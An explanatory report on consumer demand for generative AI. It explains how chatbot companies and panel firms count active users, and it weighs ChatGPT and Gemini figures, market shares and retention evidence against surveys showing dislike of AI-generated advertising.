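# Consumer demand for generative AI: what active-user figures show, and how they compare with the backlash against AI advertising

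## What is being compared

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Consumers began using it widely after the American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The evidence on how much they want it seems to conflict. The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, faster than any app before it (Varghese, 2026, *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*, Reuters). In March 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) published a survey, taken in October 2025, in which half of US consumers said they would prefer to do business with brands that keep generative AI out of their messages, advertising and content. An editor's note in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) described the technology as "incredibly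 popular despite a lot of people claiming to dislike it".

Both findings can be true of the same person. Someone might choose to redraft a letter with ChatGPT and still dislike a company's decision to show them a synthetic face in a shampoo commercial. The two populations also differ, because Sensor Tower's estimate is global and Gartner surveyed only Americans. Gartner concluded that people's growing use of generative AI does not automatically make them comfortable with brands that use it.

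That leaves open how strong consumer demand is, whether it will last, and whether dislike of AI advertising threatens it. Much of the disagreement over these points comes from loosely defined terms. The sources use "user", "demand" and "AI advertising" each in several senses, and a figure that is correct in one sense can be very misleading in another.

### The products

Consumers use generative AI mainly through three kinds of product. Chatbots, of which ChatGPT is the best known, answer typed or spoken requests in conversation. Image and video generators, such as Hailuo AI from the Chinese company MiniMax, turn a written description or an existing picture into a new picture or clip. Companion apps mainly offer a lasting relationship or role-play with an AI character. MiniMax runs one of these too, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China.

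These categories overlap. ChatGPT's users make about 1.5 billion images a week inside the chatbot, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a short digest of an interview-based report in the newsletter Big Technology. A person who opens ChatGPT only to make a birthday card still counts as a chatbot user. Chatbot figures therefore include some of the demand for image generation, and a fall in the use of a stand-alone image app does not necessarily mean that fewer people are making images.

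### Active users

An active user is a person, account or device that used a product at least once in a stated period. Adjust's *What is an active user?*, a glossary page for app developers, gives the usual periods as one day for daily active users (DAU), seven days for weekly active users (WAU) and 30 days for monthly active users (MAU).

An imaginary user, Ana, asks a chatbot on Tuesday 2 June 2026 how long to roast a chicken. On Friday 5 June she sends it a dozen messages about the lease on her flat, and she doesn't use it again that month. She adds one to the daily active users (DAU) on each of those two days and nothing on the other 28. She adds one to the weekly active users (WAU) for 1 to 7 June, however many messages she sent, and nothing for the rest of the month. She adds one to the monthly active users (MAU) for June.

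If 30 million people behaved as Ana does, each using the chatbot on two days of a single week, with those weeks spread evenly over the month, the company could truthfully announce 30 million monthly users, about 7 million weekly users, or an average of 2 million daily users. Companies choose which figure to publish. A monthly count measures reach, so the same total could come from people who use the chatbot every day or from people who use it on only two days that month.

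AI companies also differ in what they count as using the product. In the usage data behind OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), a user is active if they sent a message in the previous seven days. MiniMax, in its December 2025 draft prospectus for a Hong Kong share listing, counts every device that performed at least one action in its apps during the month, plus every registered account that logged in to its websites. Rereading an old ChatGPT answer therefore doesn't make someone active under OpenAI's rule, whereas logging in to MiniMax's Hailuo website is enough under MiniMax's. Someone who also uses the Hailuo app on a phone and a tablet can be counted three times, and MiniMax warns that it cannot guarantee that each user is a unique individual.

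Adding several companies' totals makes the double counting worse, because many people use competing products in the same month. Analysts call this multi-homing. If Ana tries three companies' chatbots in June, the industry's combined MAU rises by three.

Cumulative user counts are much higher than active-user counts. MiniMax reported more than 212 million cumulative users of its consumer products by the end of September 2025, while its average MAU over the preceding nine months was 27.6 million. The cumulative figure includes everyone who ever registered an account or activated the app on a device, even if they never returned, so it is nearly useless for judging present demand.

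### Demand at a price of zero

Economists use the word demand more strictly than headline writers do. The University of Hawaii's *2.1 Demand*, a section of an online textbook, defines it as the amount of a good that consumers are willing and able to purchase at each price. Demand is therefore a schedule of prices and amounts. In an example from Macmillan's *The Demand Curve*, buyers want 11.5 billion pounds of cotton at $0.75 a pound and 8.9 billion at $1.25. Each of those amounts is a quantity demanded, and the demand curve plots the quantity demanded at every price.

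A count of people using a free chatbot gives one point on the demand curve, the quantity demanded at a price of zero. It doesn't show how many people would use the chatbot at any other price. For example, two chatbots could each have 100 million free users, but if both started charging $5 a month, one might keep 60 million and the other 3 million. Even accurate user counts taken before the change would not reveal that difference.

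Most users of generative AI don't pay for it. OpenAI told reporters in late 2026 that ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Roughly one in twelve users therefore paid. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a paper that tests AI models on everyday consumer tasks, cites a 2025 estimate by the consultancy Bain that 97% of consumers used only free versions of AI products. The two estimates cover different products, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend.

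Free use is still some evidence of demand, because Ana spent time on the chatbot when she could have asked a search engine or a friend. But active-user figures don't distinguish a free user who would pay $10 a month if she had to from one who would leave if charged a dollar. Some free users may also value the product highly but find the free version good enough.

### Demand that lasts

Durable demand means use that continues after novelty, free offers and below-cost prices end. All three can temporarily raise user counts, and each needs a separate test.

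The effect of novelty on user counts is easiest to see around a successful launch. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, went viral when the company released its Gemini 3 model in late 2025. A count taken in a month like that includes people who came to try what their friends were posting. Distinguishing them from regular users would require a later count of the same people.

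Free offers and low prices are harder to judge from outside, because whether they can last depends on a company's costs. MiniMax says it has made an operating loss ever since it was founded. That loss includes research spending, so it does not prove that a Hailuo subscription costs more to serve than the customer pays. Prices may still have to rise, and nobody yet knows how many subscribers would accept the increase. A product can also stay free indefinitely if advertisers pay for it, as they do for much of television. Its durability then depends on whether people keep using it once the advertisements appear.

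A product's closure is weak evidence of low demand. A company may drop a product because people stopped using it, or drop one that people like because the computing power earns more elsewhere. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would end its video generator Sora, and The Verge's *OpenAI’s big numbers* noted that the company would concentrate on one "superapp" combining ChatGPT with its other tools. We would need retention and cost figures to tell which explanation applies.

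### What people say and what they choose

The two findings at the start also differ in method. A stated preference is what people say they want. In public economics, the term also refers to a way of using expertly designed surveys to value things that have no market, as described in the UK Treasury's 2020 guidance, quoted in Designing Buildings Wiki's *Stated preference valuation*. A revealed preference is what people's choices show they want. The idea goes back to 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases.

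Half of the consumers in Gartner's survey stated a preference, but they did not have to act on it by giving up a favourite brand or paying more for a rival. ChatGPT's users reveal a preference each time they open the app. Choices are also limited evidence, because they reveal a preference only among the options that a person had and knew about. If a shopper does not realise that AI made a commercial, buying the product shows nothing about their view of AI. Bundling, which means offering an AI feature inside a product that people already use, creates a similar difficulty, since some of the recorded users may never have looked for the feature.

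Price also makes it harder to compare what people say with what they buy. Suppose Ana dislikes AI advertising, says so in a survey, and then buys the advertised shampoo because it is the cheapest on the shelf. Her survey answer was still true, but the saving mattered more to her than her dislike. You would need both her survey answer and the till receipt to see this.

### Three things called "AI advertising"

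The phrase "AI advertising" covers three different things, and public reactions to one say little about the others.

AI-generated advertising, the main subject here, means advertisements whose images, video, voices or text came wholly or partly from generative AI. The product can be anything, such as a soft drink, a car or a bank account. Gartner's question covered these advertisements and also a brand's other messages and content.

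Advertisements for AI products are different from advertisements made with AI. A television commercial for a chatbot may have human actors, a human director and no synthetic images. A viewer who objects to it may distrust the company, fear for their job or find the jokes weak, none of which is a reaction to how the commercial was made.

Advertisements also appear inside AI products, such as a sponsored suggestion beside a chatbot's answer. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* argues that people often come to ChatGPT to decide what to buy or where to go, and that relevant options are valuable at that moment if they are clearly labelled. The Verge reported that OpenAI's trial of such advertisements reached more than $100 million in annualised revenue (a recent rate of income multiplied up to a full year) in under six weeks. Advertising also brought in $11.2 million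 of the $18.8 million that MiniMax earned from the companion apps Talkie and Xingye in the first nine months of 2025. These sums show how much advertisers will pay to reach users, which affects whether free products can survive, but they show very little about what people think of AI-generated images.

A single advertisement can belong to all three groups, such as an AI-generated video that promotes an image generator and appears inside a chatbot. For a headline such as "Consumers hate AI ads," it is useful to check which kind of ad the researchers showed people.

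### The questions in order

Six questions, taken in order, lead from the raw figures to a judgement about demand. A large user count is weak evidence of demand until it is clear that people keep using the product, and early revenue can mislead if subscribers cancel when a discount ends. The questions about advertising come afterwards because dislike can only reduce demand that already exists.

1. How many people use the products? The answer has to be in people, as far as the data allow, with the period and the meaning of "active" made plain.
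2. Do they stay? Retention is the share of a group of new users who are still active after a given time, and it is the main check on novelty.
3. Do they pay? The paying share is the number of paying users divided by all active users. It needs to be read together with churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given time.
4. What do people say about AI-generated advertisements? Here the wording of the question matters a good deal, as does whether the respondents had a real advertisement in front of them.
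5. What do they do when they see one? Researchers can compare the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times an advertisement was shown, for advertisements made with and without AI. They can also add a disclosure label, a notice that AI was used, and see whether behaviour changes.
6. Does the dislike reduce use of AI products? A person can avoid a brand because of its AI-generated commercial and open ChatGPT the same evening. To establish a link, researchers would need to observe both attitudes and use in the same people, or find a drop in use that followed a protest and had no better explanation.

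## Counting the people who use chatbots

OpenAI publishes the highest user count of any chatbot company. On 29 September 2026 it announced 1.2 billion weekly users, equal to about a fifth of the world's adults. That is a count of accounts and browsers, and some people have several of each. OpenAI has also changed its wording, so the figure may not cover the same products as earlier ones. To work out the number of people from such a total, a reader needs to know who counted, what they counted, over what period, in which products, and how often they counted the same person twice.

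### Who counts, and what they sell

An AI company can count visits only to its own product, and it has a commercial interest in the figures it publishes. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI first published its figure of 900 million weekly users while announcing a $110 billion funding round. OpenAI later cited "more than 1 billion" in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, an announcement about selling advertisements inside ChatGPT. Companies tend to publish figures only when they pass a round number, so outsiders have data for a few favourable dates rather than a regular series.

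Outside firms such as Sensor Tower, Apptopia and Similarweb produce panel estimates, which are user counts projected from a sample of devices or web traffic. These firms can use the same method to compare rival products, which the chatbot companies can't do. They sell their data to investors and app developers, so a striking finding about a famous product gives them useful publicity, but paying customers have reason to complain if the data is badly wrong. The firms keep much of their method private, and outsiders can rarely tell how large the errors might be.

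Venture investors also publish rankings. The best known comes from Andreessen Horowitz, an American firm that invests in AI companies and benefits when the market looks large. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) ranks websites by Similarweb's estimates of visits and mobile apps by Sensor Tower's estimates of monthly users, so it can't serve as an independent check on either company's estimates. According to the small print, some of the information comes from companies in which Andreessen Horowitz's funds have invested, and the firm has not verified it.

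Pollsters such as the Pew Research Center and Gallup ask a sample of residents whether they use chatbots, and have little to gain from a high total. A survey counts each respondent once, however many accounts they hold, but it relies on people remembering their use accurately, often covers a single country and usually leaves out children.

### Accounts, browsers and households

OpenAI counts ChatGPT users who log in by their login credentials, and those who don't by cookies, the small files that a website leaves in a browser. A footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and academic economists, describes this method. The footnote drew renewed attention in December 2026, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) summarised it.

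Suppose Ana uses two ChatGPT accounts in the same week, one for work and one for herself. She counts as two weekly users. If she also asks a question on her sister's laptop without logging in, she counts as a third, and if she clears the cookies and asks again, she counts as a fourth. The study acknowledges that the method can give a total higher than the number of distinct people. Radar Digital found no proof that OpenAI had manipulated the figures, and no reliable public estimate of how many people the 1.2 billion represents.

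It is also unclear when OpenAI began to include visitors without a login in its public totals. The timing affects estimates of growth more than estimates of how many people use the product. Double counting at a steady rate raises every total by the same proportion, so it does not change the growth rate. But when a company starts counting a new group of visitors, its total rises even if no one new has started using the product.

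Counting other units can lead to the opposite mistake. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect web traffic, used a panel of household browsing records and counted 9,481 households that visited ChatGPT's website over ten months. A couple and their teenage son who all use ChatGPT would count once. Internet addresses are even less reliable, because a whole office can share one and one person can have several in a month. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's conversations with chatbots change over time, had to treat each address as a user in one of its two datasets. The researchers discarded 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, along with about 677,000 conversations. They considered this method far less reliable than the mix of logins and cookies in their other dataset, from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

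### Weeks, months and sessions

It is easy to make mistakes when converting weekly user counts to monthly ones. Fortune (2024) converted OpenAI's 200 million weekly users to "roughly 800 million a month", which would be right only if nobody used ChatGPT in more than one week of the month. If the same people used it every week, the monthly figure would be 200 million. The true figure lies between the two, and should be much closer to 200 million for a product that people use regularly.

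Google's Gemini chatbot was gaining on ChatGPT in early 2026, but one comparison of their monthly users probably made the gap look smaller than it was. In February, *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) compared Google's figure of 750 million monthly users for Gemini with an estimated 810 million for ChatGPT, and concluded that the gap was narrowing rapidly. But OpenAI had reported 800 million *weekly* users the previous October, and *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* (Muppidi) put the figure near 900 million a couple of months later. A product's monthly count can't be smaller than its weekly count if both are made the same way, so the 810 million estimate was probably too low.

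ChatGPT's lead also looks larger when measured in sessions rather than users. OpenAI has claimed that ChatGPT gets six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. Using data from January 2026, Moore put its lead over Gemini at 2.7 times on the web and 2.5 times on mobile. The mobile figures are compatible, because Moore counted monthly users there and also found that each ChatGPT user opened the app 2.2 times as often as each Gemini user. Multiplying 2.5 by 2.2 gives a lead of 5.5 times in sessions, which is close to OpenAI's six.

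Finally, a count may cover only the website or only the app. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimates that mobile apps account for 83% of AI use worldwide and 75% in the United States. If that is roughly right, an analysis of web traffic alone misses most AI use.

### From 400 million to 1.2 billion

ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). OpenAI announced one billion on 31 July 2026 and 1.2 billion on 29 September.

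The last two figures may count users of more products than the earlier ones do. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote of "weekly ChatGPT users". In July 2026 it announced that "our models" had reached more than one billion active users, and an AFP story published by BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), explained that this covered all of the company's interfaces. Those include Codex, its programming tool, and ChatGPT Work, which lets users reach other applications. On 8 September OpenAI's finance chief wrote of "our products" in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the 1.2 billion figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users".

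News reports attributed the whole 1.2 billion to ChatGPT, and OpenAI has since done the same. Its head of consumer products, Adam Fry, told an interviewer on 2 November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and had gained 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Leaving out ChatGPT Work and Codex would change the total little, since together they had over 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Even if none of those people used ordinary ChatGPT, which is very unlikely, ChatGPT would still have about 1.165 billion.

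The dates are far enough apart to hide changes in the pace of growth, so the table converts the growth in each interval to a monthly rate, using whole months. For example, the count doubled in the eight months from February to October 2025, which is growth of about 9% a month (the eighth root of two, minus one). The last two rows split the third interval at the July announcement.

| Interval | Weekly users | Months | Growth per month | Users added per month |
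|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to October 2025 | 400m to 800m | 8 | 9.1% | 50m |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800m to 900m | 4 | 3.0% | 25m |
| February to September 2026 | 900m to 1,200m | 7 | 4.2% | 43m |
| of which February to July | 900m to 1,000m | 5 | 2.1% | 20m |
| of which July to September | 1,000m to 1,200m | 2 | 9.5% | 100m |

Subtracting all 35 million users of ChatGPT Work and Codex from the September figure would lower the third rate from 4.2% to 3.8%. Rounding has a larger effect, because OpenAI nearly always reports "more than" a round number. If the true July figure was 1.05 billion, growth over the next two months was about 7% a month instead of 9.5%.

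A gain of 200 million users in two months is still surprising for a product of this size. OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in that period, and students in many countries went back to school. A change in what OpenAI counts could also have raised the figure, and the company has not published enough detail to rule that out. The reported figure had not changed by early December, when OpenAI was still telling reporters "over 1.2 billion", according to DoNews.

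### The plateau of spring 2026

On 1 May 2026, the technology journalist Kantrowitz (2026) suggested in *Are AI’s Consumer Applications Hitting a Wall?* that consumer AI might be levelling off. His main evidence was that OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that Apptopia's estimate of daily users across chatbots had fallen in four of the previous five months.

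The missed goal was a sign that growth had slowed. ChatGPT needed to grow by just under 8% a month to go from 800 million users in early October to a billion at the end of December. It had been growing by 9% a month, so OpenAI would have reached the goal if that trend had continued. The Information, which saw internal OpenAI figures, reported that ChatGPT was approaching a billion users about seven months after the target date.

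Other evidence from that winter supports Kantrowitz. ChatGPT already had close to 900 million weekly users around December, so the 900 million announced in late February implies very little growth in between. Nolan reported that Similarweb's estimate of visits to ChatGPT's website fell for two months in a row, then rose in January but stayed below its October peak. Sensor Tower found that downloads of AI apps in Asia fell 3.3% in the first quarter of 2026, the first drop there, mainly because of China and India.

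OpenAI, however, wrote in January that its weekly and daily users were both still reaching record highs. It gave no numbers, so the statement is hard to compare with Apptopia's. The two don't strictly conflict, since Apptopia was describing chatbots as a group and OpenAI only its own products. Google's figures are stronger evidence against the plateau claim. Gemini grew from 750 million monthly users in early February to 950 million in late July, and IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026) reported that its daily users had tripled in a year.

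ChatGPT's growth nearly stopped over the winter and was still slow, at about 2% a month, through the spring and early summer. But that rate compounds to about 29% a year, and the user count then rose by another 200 million. Kantrowitz's plateau claim was a fair description of the preceding few months, but it proved wrong within five months as a forecast that consumer use had reached its ceiling.

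These figures don't measure how much each person used the products. The number of weekly users can rise while daily use falls, if new users ask one question a week and regular users ask fewer than before.

### Two totals for Gemini

Counts of Gemini's users differ widely depending on their date. Google reported 650 million monthly users in October 2025, 750 million in February 2026 and 950 million on 22 July. On 11 August it announced more than a billion, though EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) notes that it gave no exact figure. Alphabet repeated that milestone with its October 2026 results, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

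Sensor Tower estimated in a report published in June that Gemini had 662 million users. IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) gives this estimate alongside market shares for the end of May. Google had already claimed more users than that in February. If Gemini grew at a constant rate between Google's February and July figures, Google's count for the end of May would have been around 880 million. Sensor Tower's estimate is about three-quarters of that.

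Timing can't explain the gap, because Google's figure is higher even though it is earlier. The panel may include too few Gemini users, for example owners of cheap Android phones in countries where Sensor Tower has a small sample. Google may also count someone with a personal and a work account twice.

A third possibility is that Google counts use that an app panel doesn't record. Gemini is the built-in assistant on many Android phones, where holding down a button opens it, and Google has also added it to the Chrome browser, Gmail and Docs. Google says its figure counts users of the "Gemini app", but its announcements don't say whether opening the assistant on a phone counts as using the app, so the figure might include people who press the button by accident.

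The ChatGPT figures offer some help in choosing between these. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion monthly users when OpenAI's weekly count was between 900 million and a billion. We would expect a monthly figure to be somewhat higher than a weekly one, so the panel doesn't seem to undercount every chatbot by a quarter. This suggests that much of the gap comes from something particular to Gemini, most likely its place inside Google's other products. This is an inference from two firms' figures and could be wrong. Sensor Tower's lower estimate is the safer one to use when asking how many people go looking for a chatbot.

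### Market shares and double counting

Sensor Tower's report also put ChatGPT's share of the market below half. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) presented this as a possible end to the "AI honeymoon". Apptopia had put ChatGPT's share below half several months earlier.

| Chatbot | Apptopia, January 2025 | Apptopia, January 2026 | Sensor Tower, end of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
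| ChatGPT | 69.1% | 45.3% | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 25.2% | 27.7% |
| Grok | 1.6% | 15.2% | under 5% |
| Claude | not given | not given | 10.3% |

The firms' figures roughly agree for ChatGPT and Gemini but differ widely for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A difference in method is a more likely explanation than Grok losing two-thirds of its share in four months. It is safer to compare shares only within one firm's series.

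A chatbot can also lose share while its use grows. ChatGPT's share on Apptopia's measure dropped by 24 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, but its weekly users more than doubled.

Sensor Tower's market shares are evidently percentages of the sum of every chatbot's monthly users, with someone who uses two chatbots counted twice. Gemini's 662 million users are 27.7% of the market, which makes the total 2.39 billion. Claude's 245 million users are 10.3%, which makes it 2.38 billion. If Ana keeps using ChatGPT as before and also tries Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls even though its number of users hasn't changed.

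Many people use more than one chatbot. Moore reported that about 20% of people who use ChatGPT on the web in a given week also use Gemini that week. Apptopia found that one in five AI users uses several AI apps. If Moore's 20% applied to Sensor Tower's monthly totals, about 220 million of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion users would also use Gemini, making up a third of Gemini's users. The two products together would then reach about 1.54 billion accounts or devices, compared with 1.76 billion if their totals were simply added. The real overlap is probably larger, since people have more chances to try both in a month than in a week.

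### Assistants inside other products

Bundling can make the totals too high or too low. They are too high when a product's whole audience counts as users of AI. Moore's ranking now includes CapCut, a video editor with 736 million monthly mobile users, because its most popular features depend on AI, but some of those people may only be trimming clips. Yandex Browser, a Russian web browser with 71 million monthly users, is among the ten largest mobile AI products because it contains an assistant called Alice. That figure includes people who use the browser to read the news and never use Alice.

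Users of Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in a conversational form, are harder to classify. Google said in July 2026 that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users. They get answers from a kind of chatbot, but most of them had come to search the web, as they had for years, and Google offered them the option there. Adding them to Gemini's users would also count many people twice, because both products draw on Google's existing customers.

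Bundling an assistant into an app that nobody classes as AI makes its users harder to count. Meta offers its assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, yet Sensor Tower gives Meta AI less than 5% of the market. A count of people who open a separate Meta AI app would miss anyone who uses the assistant only in WhatsApp. Similar counts would miss people who use Gemini in Gmail or Claude in Excel, and those who text instructions to AI agents. Moore concedes that the ranking increasingly undercounts the products people use most.

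The best evidence of demand comes from products people have to seek out, such as the ChatGPT app or website. When an AI feature built into Google Search has a billion users, that figure mainly reflects how many people use Google.

### Ages, countries and China

Population surveys can check these totals because they count people directly. For example, a company might report 20 million weekly accounts in a country with 50 million adults, while a survey finds that 30% of adults, or 15 million, used its chatbot in the past week. The 5 million difference would be some mixture of teenagers, duplicate accounts and adults who forgot. Nobody can check the whole 1.2 billion this way, because OpenAI doesn't publish user numbers for every country and no single survey covers the world.

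The closest substitute is OpenAI's study with the economists, which estimated that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, when the weekly count was about 700 million. The study relied on the company's own records, so doubts about duplicate accounts remain. Adults between 18 and 25 sent nearly half of the messages, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), but they could do so while making up much less than half of the users. The study left out minors, as most surveys do, so a survey of adults should find fewer users than the company reports, even if nobody has a second account.

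Reports sometimes get the size of the online population wrong. TNW wrote that a billion weekly users meant roughly one in eight people online opened ChatGPT in a given week. That would require eight billion people online, which is nearly everyone alive. About six billion people are online, so the proportion is closer to one in six.

Use also varies a great deal between countries. Moore combined web visits and mobile users per head into an index covering the products in the ranking. Singapore came first, followed by the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and South Korea, and the United States was 20th. Surveys of AI use are most often American, so they describe a country with lower use per head than 19 others on this index. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT's users on individual plans were becoming more global, so surveys from any one rich country will become a poorer guide to the worldwide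 total.

China is the largest gap in these counts. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity are hardly used there, because the government requires AI providers to register, keep data in the country and follow its censorship rules. People in China use domestic chatbots such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao, which is made by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. DeepSeek also has users abroad, and about a third of its web traffic comes from China, 7% from Russia and nearly 7% from the United States. Western panel firms have limited data on the Chinese market, partly because Google's app store doesn't operate on the mainland. Sensor Tower's count of 2.4 billion probably includes only some of China's users, and OpenAI's 1.2 billion includes almost none.

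### How many people

Sensor Tower's 2.4 billion monthly users are summed over all chatbots, so anyone who uses several is counted more than once. If one in five people uses several chatbots, as Apptopia found, and each of those uses two, then every 100 people are counted as 120 users, and the 2.4 billion users are 2 billion people. If they use three each, the estimate is 1.7 billion people. Duplicate accounts and devices would lower the estimate further by an unknown amount, and fuller coverage of China would raise it.

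A more cautious estimate counts only the two largest products. ChatGPT and Gemini together had about 1.54 billion monthly users in May 2026 assuming a 20% overlap, or 1.32 billion assuming 40%. About a quarter of the lower figure would have to be duplicates for the total to fall below one billion people. That is conceivable, but the estimate leaves out everyone who uses only Claude, Grok or a Chinese chatbot, and it predates the 200 million users that OpenAI reported gaining over the summer.

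So more than a billion people very likely use a chatbot at least once a month. The total could plausibly be 1.5 billion, but the published evidence is too weak to support 2 billion.

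## Testing whether users stay

A billion monthly users could be people who use chatbots regularly, or newcomers who try one, lose interest and leave. MAU would be the same in both cases as long as enough newcomers kept arriving, so analysts have to follow the same people over time to distinguish regular use from trial.

### The retention curve

A cohort is a group of people who started using a product in the same period. Suppose 1,000 people first open a chatbot in January, and 600 of them use it in February, 480 in March, 430 in April, 410 in May and 405 in June. The cohort's retention, the percentage who use the chatbot in a given month, is then 60%, 48%, 43%, 41% and 40.5%. Plotting those percentages against the months since January gives the cohort's retention curve.

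Most curves drop steeply at first because people who were merely curious leave early. A curve that then flattens shows that the chatbot is keeping its remaining users. In the example, 40% of the cohort left after the first month, but only about 1% of the remaining users left between May and June, so roughly 400 people seem to have formed a habit. If the curve had kept falling towards zero, the chatbot would eventually have lost the whole cohort, however many people had tried it.

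Analysts can draw different retention curves from the same data, depending on how they treat gaps in use. If Ana uses a chatbot in January, skips February and returns in March, a strict count drops her in February and a loose one keeps her. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) used a loose count in *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, keeping anyone who returned in any later month. The firm also argued that people who find an AI model that suits them early on tend to stay, while later arrivals move on to the next new model. If so, a product's first cohort is a poor guide to how long its newest users will stay.

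### Two chatbots with ten million users

Two hypothetical chatbots, Holdfast and Revolve, each have 10 million monthly active users. Every month, Holdfast loses 5% of its users and signs up 500,000 new ones, while Revolve loses half and signs up 5 million. Neither total changes, so a ranking by monthly active users would show a tie. Over a year, though, Holdfast needs 6 million new users to maintain its total, and Revolve needs 60 million.

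Now suppose sign-ups fall by half at both companies, perhaps because most people who were curious about chatbots have already tried one.

| Months after sign-ups halve | Holdfast's MAU | Revolve's MAU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0m | 10.0m |
| 1 | 9.8m | 7.5m |
| 3 | 9.3m | 5.6m |
| 6 | 8.7m | 5.1m |
| 12 | 7.7m | 5.0m |

Revolve loses 44% of its users in three months, while Holdfast loses 23% in a year. In this simple model, MAU eventually settles at the number of monthly sign-ups divided by the share of users who leave each month. Both chatbots would end up at 5 million, but Holdfast would take several years to get there. A real product with a flattening retention curve would do better than Holdfast, because few of its long-standing users would leave.

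Cohort data would have shown the difference before the slowdown. Three months after signing up, 86% of Holdfast's new users are still active, compared with 12.5% of Revolve's.

### Days of use

Monthly retention is a poor measure of how often people use a product, since Ana counts as retained if she opens the chatbot just once that month. Analysts therefore also divide average daily users by monthly users. If a product averages 3 million daily users and has 10 million monthly users, its DAU/MAU ratio is 30%, which means the average monthly user used it on nine days out of 30.

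The ratio can't replace a retention curve. A game that people play every day for a month and then delete has a high ratio but terrible retention, while a program that people use only to file their taxes has a low ratio but high retention. A burst of sign-ups also temporarily lowers the ratio, because someone who joins on the 25th counts fully towards that month's MAU but can add to DAU on only a few days.

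The data firm Yipit estimated the ratio at 36% for ChatGPT and 21% for Gemini, according to *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025). The ratios calculated from Sensor Tower's user counts in the same article are 25% for Grok and 16% for the Meta AI app. Gemini was growing fast at the time, so its ratio may understate how often its established users came back.

ChatGPT's ratio seems to have risen a great deal. *Generative AI Apps Struggle With Retention and Engagement* reported an early comparison in which it was only 14%, against 64% for YouTube and 85% for WhatsApp. The methods may differ, but probably not by enough to explain a jump from 14% to 36%. People still use ChatGPT far less regularly than a messaging app.

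### Who leaves and who comes back

Yipit also estimated that 50% of ChatGPT's desktop users were still active in their twelfth month, compared with 25% of Gemini's. This is good evidence that ChatGPT has a large group of habitual users, because a product like Revolve would have almost nobody left after a year. Sensor Tower estimated that OpenAI's video app Sora retained fewer than 8% of its users at day 30. Yipit's twelfth-month figure is only one point on the retention curve, so it can't show whether the curve has flattened. Desktop users are also probably more likely than phone users to need ChatGPT for work or study, so the 50% may not hold for everyone.

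The most detailed evidence for phones comes from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the May edition of a monthly brief. Apptopia sorted users by how often they used AI apps and tracked their moves between groups from month to month.

| Group in one month | What they did the next month |
|---|---|
| High-frequency users | 68% stayed in the group and almost none stopped |
| Medium-frequency users | About a third stayed, 17% moved up, and about half moved down or stopped |
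| Low-frequency users | 23% stayed and 50% stopped |
| Former users | 24% to 25% came back |

High-frequency users grew from 6.8% to 8.5% of the base between December 2025 and April 2026, while all active users grew from 32.1% to 35.0%. If both figures are shares of the same base, about a quarter of active users were in the high-frequency group in April. Apptopia compares that group to locked-in subscribers, which goes a little too far. If 68% stay each month and the months are independent, only 31% remain in the group for three months in a row. But nearly all of those who leave the group keep using AI, just less often.

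By contrast, half of low-frequency users stop each month, up from 47% at the start of the period. Many people who have stopped return later, so this looks more like occasional use than rejection.

Apptopia found that 9% to 10% of people who had never used AI tried it each month, yet the share who had never used it fell only from 42.3% to 40.3%. At that rate of trial, it should have fallen below 30% in four months. Apptopia may keep adding phones to its panel without being able to see their owners' earlier AI use, so some apparent first-time users may have used AI before getting a new phone.

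### Time spent

Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) put time spent in generative AI apps at 17.2 billion hours in the first half of 2025 and projected 36 billion for the first half of 2026, which had not ended when the firm published the figure on 16 June.

Time spent more than doubled in a year, but most of the increase came in the first six months. TechCrunch's *Consumers spent more on mobile apps than games in 2025* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's total for 2025 as 48 billion hours, which leaves 30.8 billion for the second half. If the two reports cover the same apps, time spent grew by 79% from the first half of 2025 to the second, and then by 17% over the next six months.

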